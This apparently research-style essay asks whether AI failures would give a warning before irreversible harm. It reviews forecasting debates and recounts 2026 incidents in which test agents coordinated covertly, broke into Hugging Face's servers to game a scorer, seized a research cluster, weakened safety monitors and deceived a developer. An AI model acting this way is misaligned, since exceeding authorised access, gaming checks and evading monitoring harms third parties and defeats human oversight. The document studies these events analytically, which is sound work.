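Like *AI 2027*, the forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath. But their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low for Cybench and only about half the real figure for revenue, even though most of them already expected AI to progress very fast. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, so they weren't a cross-section of experts. Half thought machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

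Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected them later, which makes it hard to use the year's results to decide between a fast takeoff and a slow one. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance, and thinks 2025 had an 80% chance of going roughly as it did if a fast takeoff is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. The year's results should raise that 20% only to 25%.

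A sceptic who commented on *Checking in on AI-2027* said he expected much the same as the scenario until the start of 2027. He starts to disagree at Agent-2, when AI can more or less carry on AI research without people. Evidence about research speed-up, such as METR's, therefore tests the disputed part of the scenario far better than any number of correct benchmark predictions, though it is harder for outsiders to check.

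Both *AI 2027* and the survey's forecasters predicted that the public would become worried sooner than it did. In August 2026, AI Futures Project called public concern its biggest error, because the polling question it had chosen showed no increase. It suspects the question was a poor one, since people talked about AI much more than they had a year earlier.

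## Whether a warning would come before irreversible harm

A pace score can show whether AI is reaching the abilities in *AI 2027* on schedule, but not whether anything will alarm people in time. The stories can't show this either, because their writers chose to have the public learn about Agent-4 from a leaked memo and never learn about Sable. Researchers who have debated the question disagree about how AI systems will fail, how long people will have to react, and how big a failure must be to count as a warning.

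### The case for an early warning

Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, expects plenty of visible failures. He told Kokotajlo in 2020 that AI employees might embezzle funds and AI soldiers might desert. He thought such failures would be rare compared with the amount of work AI does, but that the occasional spectacular one would convince most people there was a serious problem.

One reason to expect a warning is that weaker systems come first. An AI that could defeat every government's defences will have predecessors that could defeat only a bank's. If some of those predecessors also have harmful aims, they will probably be caught causing harm. Similarly, everyone knows that people deceive each other because enough of them do it badly.

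The number of AI systems in use also makes a visible failure more likely. Suppose a model does 100 million tasks a day and deliberately does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10 million, or ten times a day. Even if the public hears about only one in a thousand of these incidents, there will be a news story roughly once every 100 days.

Gradual progress would give people time to notice these failures and act on them. Progress is also uneven, so an AI might be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether it will get caught. And developers replace their models often, so an AI that can't align its successor has less to lose by trying something desperate.

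### How narrow the dangerous range is

In 2020, Kokotajlo was pessimistic about getting a warning before irreversible harm. He thought there was only a narrow range of ability between an AI too weak to do frightening damage and one too capable to fail if it tried to take over the world. AI systems might improve past that range before any of them did anything alarming.

Christiano asked whether the same was true of humans. Many people can kill or terrify others, but hardly any could take over a country, so the range between those two levels of ability is enormous for humans.

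Kokotajlo replied that they were using different standards. His definition required an event to change the minds of half the sceptics, and he thought only an attempt to take over the world would do that. He expected sceptics to dismiss an AI that embezzled money as an isolated case. If an event had to persuade only 10% of them, he agreed that smaller failures would count. He also accepted that he had been wrong to consider only single events, since a series of minor ones could persuade just as many people and was much more likely.

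Much of the disagreement was therefore about how large a warning has to be. The rest was about whether people who see an AI commit an ordinary crime would conclude that a more capable AI might do something far worse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a warning would come before irreversible harm, though their short answer in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is "Maybe." They argue that the harm an AI does may not grow in proportion to its ability. They compare AI to primates, which did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon when they were a tenth of the way to becoming human. In the same way, they argue, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet.

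The comparison explains why the damage could stay small until very late, but it doesn't show that AI systems would behave well until then. Yudkowsky and Soares list many bad signs from before August 2025, including models that cheated on programming tasks, pretended to share their developers' aims, or tried to blackmail people in laboratory tests. They recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. When it happened, they say, most people shrugged, partly because each case had a reassuring explanation, such as that the model did it only occasionally, that the test was contrived, or that the model was playing a role. A slightly more competent attempt the following year then attracts little attention.

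### Whether a misaligned AI would wait

An AI whose goals differ from its developers' has a good reason to behave well until nobody can stop it, because it could lose everything if it acted against them sooner and failed. Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." Any warning therefore has to come from a much less capable AI.

Steady progress doesn't guarantee a warning from one of these weaker systems. An AI can take over without warning only if it is able to seize control, deceive people, and judge whether it is ready. If it learns to deceive people and judge its chances several years before it can seize control, it will behave well during those years, however smoothly its abilities improve. If its judgement develops last, it will probably try too early and fail. The case for expecting a warning depends on the order in which these abilities appear, which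 nobody knows.

Christiano doubted that all AI systems would share a single patient plan. In 2020, he gave perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that they would all want to take over the world and that the only frightening event would be a failed attempt to do so. If their aims vary, some will be impatient or careless.

But he also thought it much more likely that developers would gradually eliminate the careless failures and be left with only those in which a system waits before acting. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect the most dangerous systems to show little sign of danger. The earlier, clumsier failures would then be the only warning, and they would help only if people drew conclusions from them about systems that seem well behaved.

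Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong. The retraining removes the warning and may leave the cause in place. They contrast this with NASA's response to the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and to redesign the cabin.

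This claim is too sweeping, because researchers can sometimes find a cause. In the Anthropic experiment on cheating described earlier, telling the model that cheating was acceptable prevented most of its other misbehaviour, which gave the researchers the kind of explanation an engineer would want. But they had designed that failure themselves. It is much harder to find the cause of an unexpected failure in a model that millions of people use.

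### Takeoff and an unseen point of no return

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, worries that the most convincing warnings would come too late. He calls a warning convincing if it makes more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. An AI might need to be able to copy itself and survive outside its developers' control before it could cause such a warning, and by then the point of no return may have passed. When Segerie asked one researcher what would change his mind, the researcher said an AI taking over a datacentre, which Segerie thought would probably be too late. He adds that people might be happy at that stage and not know they were already doomed.

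People might not notice that they are losing control, partly because it can happen gradually. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, uses a three-level scale. A "deviation" causes harm that people can easily contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and a "strict" one is permanent.

Such a scale could support either side. If events move up it one level at a time, the lower levels are warnings. But the paper also notes that some losses may be hard to reverse once AI systems are widely integrated into society. A government that relies on AI for tax collection, logistics and cybersecurity might find that it can't switch the systems off, even though no single event looked like an accident. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds that there is no common, clear definition of loss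 of control, which makes early warnings harder to identify.

A fast takeoff makes all of this worse, because it shortens the warning interval but not the time that an investigation takes.

The best reply is that the warning interval may begin before the takeoff. An AI can do something alarming without automating research. In 2026, while people still directed most AI research, agents from leading companies broke into real organisations' computers. If these incidents count as alarming harm, the interval has already started, and its early part ran at close to the ordinary pace. Because the fast part comes last, this early start helps only if people use the slow part.

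### What different kinds of warning would show

A disaster can frighten people about AI without telling them much about superintelligence. The table compares four kinds of event.

| Kind of warning | Example | What it would show | A reassuring interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A terrorist makes a pathogen with an AI's help | AI can give people dangerous abilities | The problem is bad people, and good people need better AI |
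| Accident | An AI's mistake shuts down a power grid | People relied on a system that wasn't reliable | A more capable AI would not have made the mistake |
| Misaligned action | A company catches its AI secretly copying itself to outside computers | An AI pursued a goal its developers didn't intend, in the real world | This model was badly trained, and the next one will be fine |
| Laboratory finding | A model hides its abilities during a test | The behaviour can occur under at least some conditions | The test was contrived |

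Of the possible warning shots, misuse could cause the most deaths and still be weak evidence about misalignment, because the AI does what its user wants. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that after an AI-assisted biological attack, companies would ask for freedom to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that a cleverer AI would have noticed the trick.

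People might not find out that AI was involved in a disaster. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza came from, and a pathogen designed with an AI's help might look natural. The AI company's records might reveal the AI's role, but the company may have deleted them or prefer to keep quiet. A careful attacker would also spread the work over several accounts or use an open model with no central records. A severe pandemic could also absorb governments' attention while AI development continued, which might help push the world past the point of no return.

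The post lists eight conditions for a warning shot that leads to effective action. The event must be likely, happen early enough, make a strong impression, come suddenly, and surprise people. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development as a result, and a workable policy must be ready. Many frightening events would not turn people against AI development. If AI-written software let one military drone beat ten others, for example, generals would probably be impressed and want more such software.

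Cyberattacks show how differently people can react to similar harms. In 2015, attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the outage made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline caused no physical damage, but the company stopped pumping fuel, drivers queued at petrol stations, and the White House became involved. An AI-assisted attack that disrupted daily life would get attention, though the post predicts that much of the reaction would be a demand for AI-assisted defence.

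Accidents are even weaker evidence. If an AI brings down a power grid by mistake, the accident shows that people trusted it too much, but it also makes AI look incompetent, so people who see it may find superintelligence harder to believe in.

A misaligned action would be the most informative warning. A company that caught its AI copying itself to outside computers would learn that the AI had an unintended goal, some ability to act on it, and a willingness to get around security. The incident would disprove the view that AI systems never do such things outside laboratories, but it would not prove that a superintelligence would do the same or that developers couldn't fix the problem.

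*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recommends analysing misuse and loss of control separately, partly because the evidence for loss of control is thinner. It finds only "weak plausibility" for most of the components that a loss of control would require. If the two were combined, a disaster caused by misuse would raise people's estimates of the risk of misalignment without good reason. A disaster can still help bring about a policy that someone already wanted, even if the policy doesn't address its cause. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the American invasion of Iraq. Some officials already wanted to topple Iraq's government, and the invasion followed attacks that Iraq had little to do with.

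Laboratory findings can come early, harm nobody and be repeated, but it's hard to know what they predict. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) observes that existing studies don't establish which combination of behaviours would mean that an AI is approaching loss of control, and which behaviours are isolated failures in particular tests. It proposes assessing 13 aspects of a system's behaviour together. Until researchers agree on a framework like this, a sceptic can reasonably dismiss almost any single finding.

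### A simple model of the chance of a useful warning

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that visible failures happen at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of r per year, and that the warning interval lasts w years. The chance of at least one failure during the interval is

1 − e^(−rw)

For the failure to be useful, people must also recognise it as a sign of a larger danger and respond adequately in time. Suppose that the chance of recognition is 50% and the chance of an adequate response, given recognition, is 30%. With one failure a year on average, the results are:

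| Warning interval | At least one visible failure | Recognised | Adequate response in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 95% | 48% | 14% |
| 6 months | 39% | 20% | 6% |

With a three-year interval, a visible failure is almost certain, but a good outcome is still unlikely. The failure rate is the input that matters least in that row. Doubling it would raise the final figure from 14% to only 15%, while doubling the chance of an adequate response would raise the figure to 29%. The failure rate matters much more in the six-month row, where doubling it would raise the final figure from 6% to over 9%.

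Each of the arguments above changes a different input:

| Argument | Input it changes |
|---|---|
| Many copies work for many people | Raises the rate of failures |
| Weaker systems come first and progress is gradual | Lengthens the interval |
| The range between too weak and too strong is narrow | Shortens the interval |
| A capable misaligned AI waits | Lowers the rate of misaligned actions, but not of accidents or misuse |
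| Takeoff is fast | Shortens the interval and lowers the chance of responding in time |
| The point of no return passes unseen | Ends the interval earlier than people think |
| Every failure has a reassuring explanation | Lowers the chance of recognition |
| A disaster makes people want more AI | Lowers the chance of an adequate response |

The assumption that failures are independent is the weakest part of the model. A million copies of one AI are less independent than a million people because they share the same training and probably the same goals, so if one copy waits, the others probably will too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems are careless and fail visibly twice a year, and a 50% chance that they are patient and never do. The average rate is still one a year, but the chance of a visible failure within three years falls from 95% to about 50%. Adding more copies would barely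 raise that chance, because in the patient case none of them would fail visibly.

Developers also respond to each failure, which affects how likely later ones are. If their fixes halve the rate of visible failures every year, starting from one a year, the chance of at least one within three years is about 72%.

The result could be higher or lower depending on how society reacts to repeated failures. The first table assumes that society gets one chance to understand the danger, however many failures there are. If each failure instead has an independent 15% chance of leading to an adequate response, the chance of getting one within three years rises from 14% to 36%. A series of minor events, which Kokotajlo came to think more likely, would have this benefit. But if people get used to failures, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, each failure is less likely than the last to lead to an adequate response,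 and the overall chance falls back towards 14% or below it.

A warning must also come early enough for people to respond. Suppose that any adequate response takes at least four months, and that the 30% is the chance of one when there is enough time. In a six-month interval, only a failure in the first two months leaves enough time, so the final figure drops from 6% to about 2%. In a three-year interval, it barely changes. A short takeoff therefore reduces the chance of a useful warning more than the simple formula implies, because it leaves less time for failures to occur and most of those that do occur come too late.

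### What forecasters have estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has asked forecasters about several of these inputs. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", who have unusually good records on short-term questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues put related questions to experts and superforecasters in July 2023.

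| Event | Concerned experts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot by 2030 (Rosenberg and colleagues) | 17% | 3% |
| Two warning shots by 2030, the second killing more people (Rosenberg and colleagues) | 5% or 9% | About 0.2% |
| A costly incident by 2030 after which developers or experts conclude that a leading company's AI was deceptive (McCaslin and colleagues) | 66% | 32% |
| AI systems stopping many people from voting, travelling or using their money, by 2030 (McCaslin and colleagues) | 37% | 16% |
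| Developers disabling an expensive AI because it sought power, by 2050 (McCaslin and colleagues) | 54% | 38% |

Rosenberg and colleagues give medians and McCaslin and colleagues give averages, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The samples are also tiny, with about five experts answering each question in the second study. Still, the estimates clearly depend heavily on what counts as a warning. Concerned experts thought a costly deception was fairly likely by 2030, but that a pair of increasingly deadly events was very unlikely.

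Forecasters disagreed about whether a warning would be good or bad news. The concerned group in the first study put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 32% if there was a warning shot by 2030 and 22% if there wasn't. A warning would be evidence that AI was more dangerous than they had expected, but it might also make governments act. Their answers combine both effects, so the higher figure doesn't mean they thought warnings were harmful.

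For the two increasingly deadly events, which of these effects was larger differed between the concerned group's two sets of answers. When the group answered quickly, the events raised their estimate from 23% to 37%. When they spent longer on a version of the question, the events lowered it from 23% to 17%. With so few people, the reversal could be chance, but it could also mean that some of them took more account of the public response when they had time to think. Three participants had already lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

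Sceptics said that real demonstrations of danger would sway them more than theory. If evaluators found by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. That would still be far below the concerned group's estimate, so the two sides might continue to disagree even after a finding that one of them regarded as decisive.

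The experts in the second study seemed to expect dangerous AI systems to show warning signs. McCaslin and colleagues report that the experts would, on average, multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 1.4 if an AI were disabled for seeking power by 2050, and by 0.6 if that didn't happen. Since they gave the event a 54% chance, these figures imply that about three quarters of the futures in which AI causes extinction would include this kind of warning. Someone who thinks a misaligned AI would wait before seeking power should find the absence of a warning much less reassuring.

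*Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, concerned a warning shot in Kokotajlo's sense, meaning one that changes minds. To count, a single event had to directly make several major AI organisations turn sharply towards alignment work. Traders at one point gave this an 18% chance. The question excluded the gradual effect of many smaller events, the route to changing minds that Kokotajlo had come to think more likely.

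The most recent estimates come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey run from 19 May to 10 June about the chance of a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which are among the kinds of event that give the least evidence about an AI's goals.

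The experts' answers imply roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035, or about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one during a three-year warning interval is only 11%, compared with 95% at the rate of one a year used in the illustration. If it takes a disaster of this size to alarm people, a warning in time is unlikely even with a fairly slow takeoff. If break-ins by AI agents are enough to alarm them, the rate is already much higher than 4% a year. The survey closed about a month before the largest of the 2026 incidents, so the forecasters could not take that incident into account.

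As a rough guide to how governments might respond, the median expert in the same survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That is higher than the 30% assumed in the model, but restricting one release is a much smaller step than an adequate response to a misaligned AI. Such a restriction might not affect an AI like Agent-4, which OpenBrain never planned to release.

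## Were the agent incidents of 2026 a warning shot?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of the break-in, calls it a "warning shot" for OpenAI and for the world. Others blame the way OpenAI ran the test, and some doubt that the incident offers much evidence about catastrophe.

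### The break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to keep it away from the internet and other agents.

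Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that in 30–40% of the programs, the specified flaw cannot be used to reach the flag, according to METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. The next day, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in a service they all used.

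About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check the record of their work and fail them for not using the specified flaw, so hundreds of agents started looking for ways to fool the scorer. On 11 July, they entered Hugging Face's systems as part of this search, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

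The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They went from one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped abruptly early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

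By 19 July, agents also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Some of them ran on a different internal model and used material that the earlier agents had left behind.

### How the companies found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It could tell that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent but didn't know whose it was, and it reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

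Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to its own agents. Investigators then found Hugging Face login details in files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of those login details because of the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, and OpenAI gives the dates:

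- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents on ExploitGym that were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the shared service, staff discovered that some had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. The leaders in charge of the response were not aware of the message board, and testing resumed two days later.

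OpenAI also had software that checks models' reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI says the version it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff find the evidence against Agent-4, and the public learns of it from a leak. In July 2026, the victim told the public about the attack before the developer knew its own agents were responsible.

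### What the investigators concluded about motive

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

The investigators had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found several reasons for most of them, classifying 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 as seeking access and login details more broadly. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

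OpenAI puts more weight on ordinary cheating. It says a primary cause of the incident was that agents looked up solutions online, though it agrees that many kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. It also attributes the incident to the agents' persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, their unauthorised communication, and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, because both describe agents trying to pass a test by illegitimate means.

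The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they already had. Neither investigation found that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

METR's conclusions have some unusual weaknesses. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule this out. The investigators also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI and METR agreed on the questions, but OpenAI chose the dates covered. OpenAI could also remove private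 information, although METR says the report notes any important removal.

### Other incidents

The Hugging Face incident was the largest of many. The table draws on AP's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), The Indian Express's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors* and the Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

| Date in 2026 | System | What it affected | Cause given |
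|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May and 9 June | Unidentified agents, behaving much like OpenAI's | A Canadian government website, which they apparently failed to break into | None; OpenAI was reviewing the findings (AP) |
| 18 July | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | Philadelphia police received a false tip about an unsolved murder, which never got past the spam filter | The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages (AP) |
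| Summer | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during a British government test | It invented identities to press a real software developer into accepting malware | Its first attempts at a simulated break-in had failed (AP) |
| 3 and 6 October | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Internal safety monitoring, which each weakened during coding work | The agents took routine instructions as permission; OpenAI had no satisfying explanation (The Indian Express) |
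| Autumn | An OpenAI agent | Nothing; it wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an outsider but never ran them | Possibly a side effect of training against malicious instructions (Hindustan Times) |

Counts of such incidents vary enormously because people count different things. By the end of July, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) that quotes Axios. Most of those episodes are presumably minor.

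In November, California sued OpenAI. The state claims OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report based on NBC News. No court has ruled on this claim. If it is true, the public heard about at most a third of OpenAI's failures, and the visible failures that Christiano and others expect will be fewer than the actual failures.

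### Did the agents pursue goals against instructions?

ExploitGym's instructions were to use only the specified flaw. METR found that the agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server". Another explained why it was carrying on anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". None alerted a human, and a search of the transcripts found at most six that considered doing so.

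The agents' restraint was sometimes easy to overcome. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

Some agents also ran experiments on the scoring system that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help agents with other tasks. This is hard to explain if each agent was trying to maximise its own score. OpenAI found that some had stopped thinking about their tasks and were gathering access and login details because these might be useful to the group. This resembles how Agent-4 comes to value resources in *AI 2027*, although the real agents did it for only a few days and usually with the scorer in mind.

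All of this counts as misalignment, since the agents pursued something their developers did not intend. But they were still trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them, and nobody found evidence of a goal that would have persisted after the test.

Claude Mythos 5 was also hard to redirect. According to AP, Anthropic found that the model tended to continue its attack even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

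Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. Hindustan Times also cites a United Nations scientific panel, which defines "loss of control" as a situation where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI. The July incident partly fits that definition, because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for weeks but could shut them down once it understood what they were doing.

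### Did OpenAI set bad tasks and contain the agents poorly?

OpenAI's figures show that the impossible tasks mattered a great deal. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

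The scoring may also have encouraged cheating. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two colleagues pointed out that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian report based on Fortune.

Suppose a pass is worth 1 point, a failure 0, and cheating succeeds with probability p. An agent that can't solve the task expects p points from cheating and none from honesty, so cheating is worth trying even if it almost never works. If getting caught cost c points, cheating would be worthwhile only if

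p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 9 points, the agent would need to be more than 90% sure of getting away with it.

ExploitGym's scoring alone can't explain why the agents behaved this way, because a test score doesn't change a model unless developers train on it. But OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded similar cheating, which became more common as training went on. Financiarul also describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting loopholes. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one it attacked systems outside its task to get the answers.

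Better safeguards would have helped a great deal. When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. In *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported that Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, compared such safeguards to seat belts and brakes, which should be in place before a car starts driving.

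These facts explain why the agents looked for a way around the test and why nobody stopped them, but they don't excuse what the agents did when they found one. People also get impossible tasks at work, and very few respond by breaking into another company. If developers can rely on an agent only when every task is fair and every barrier holds, they can't safely give it much freedom.

Poor containment also does not explain some of the other incidents. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra weakened safety monitoring during routine coding, when they had no impossible test to pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 had ordinary web access when it sent the police a false tip. Those two cases look more like bad judgement than determined cheating, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented them, and a fairer test might not have either.

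### Did the companies exaggerate?

An AI company can benefit from a frightening story about its models, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Hindustan Times uses the phrase "Silicon Valley theatre" to describe the industry's repeated calls for a slowdown, which companies rarely seem to follow themselves. Blaming "rogue" agents can also distract from a company's own negligence.

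The break-in itself was real. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected it without OpenAI's help and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its own logs. The login details OpenAI found matched ones Hugging Face knew the attacker had taken.

Descriptions of the "swarm", the agents' word for themselves, are easier to exaggerate. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol may have overstated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. They were very good at getting into systems but much worse at deciding whether it was worth doing. Many of their projects failed, and they got in each other's way. They confidently predicted when their virtual computers would restart and were wrong. By 13 July, they still had not found a general way to fool the scorer, which was not making the check they expected.

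The companies later corrected some details. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, which made the incident slightly bigger. California's lawsuit likewise accuses OpenAI of telling the public too little about its failures.

Some predictions based on the incident are much more speculative than the company's account of it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Breaking into one company's servers is evidence that agents can do serious damage, but it doesn't establish that timetable. When failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic systems in November, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might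 be responsible. Investigators found a software bug, a network-capacity problem and a faulty router installation or something similar. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports no evidence of an attack.

### Applying the definitions of a warning shot

The Hugging Face break-in was a warning shot if the term means an incident that could move decision-makers to take larger risks seriously. Hundreds of agents knowingly exceeded their instructions, cooperated in ways their developer had not allowed and broke into a real company, and the developer did not notice for more than a week. The break-in counts even though better tests might have prevented it, since people still call Three Mile Island a warning shot although better procedures would have prevented that accident. It also fits the narrower definition of a public display of misalignment that falls short of existential catastrophe,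 although the public saw it only afterwards.

The smaller incidents are less clearly warning shots. A false tip that ends up in a spam folder is unlikely to alarm anyone by itself. Claude Mythos 5's attempt to deceive a real developer is a better candidate, because it continued despite correction.

To count as a warning shot under Kokotajlo's definition, the event would have to change the minds of more than half the sceptics. The evidence that it did is weak. OpenAI's leaders changed how they run tests, but the company already took such risks seriously. Ortutay and colleagues describe the disclosure as a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had been warning about AI for years. One of them, Nate Soares, said people should take it as a warning not to make AI systems smarter.

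People who were not already worried could interpret the incidents differently. In November, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the company the agents attacked, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). He was therefore not alarmed in Kokotajlo's sense. He is one person, and he has a business reason to defend open models, but his view shows how easily someone can accept every fact about the break-in and still reject the larger conclusion.

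The strictest definition, the Effective Altruism Forum's, requires a global catastrophe. The July incident came nowhere near that.

### What the incidents imply about more dangerous systems

The July agents were unlike the most worrying AI in the scenarios, which behaves well until nobody can stop it. They wrote their plans in reasoning that people could read and left tens of thousands of messages where OpenAI could find them. METR estimates that at least 20% of them showed interest in tampering with the records of their actions, but nearly always to fool the automatic scorer. It found only weak and rare signs that they wanted to hide from people.

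The incident is therefore good evidence that careless misaligned agents exist, but poor evidence about patient ones. If careless agents would have attacked Hugging Face in July whether or not their successors turn out to be patient, the attack shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how those successors will behave. The questions that matter most here are whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances and how their behaviour arose in training, and METR did not investigate either.

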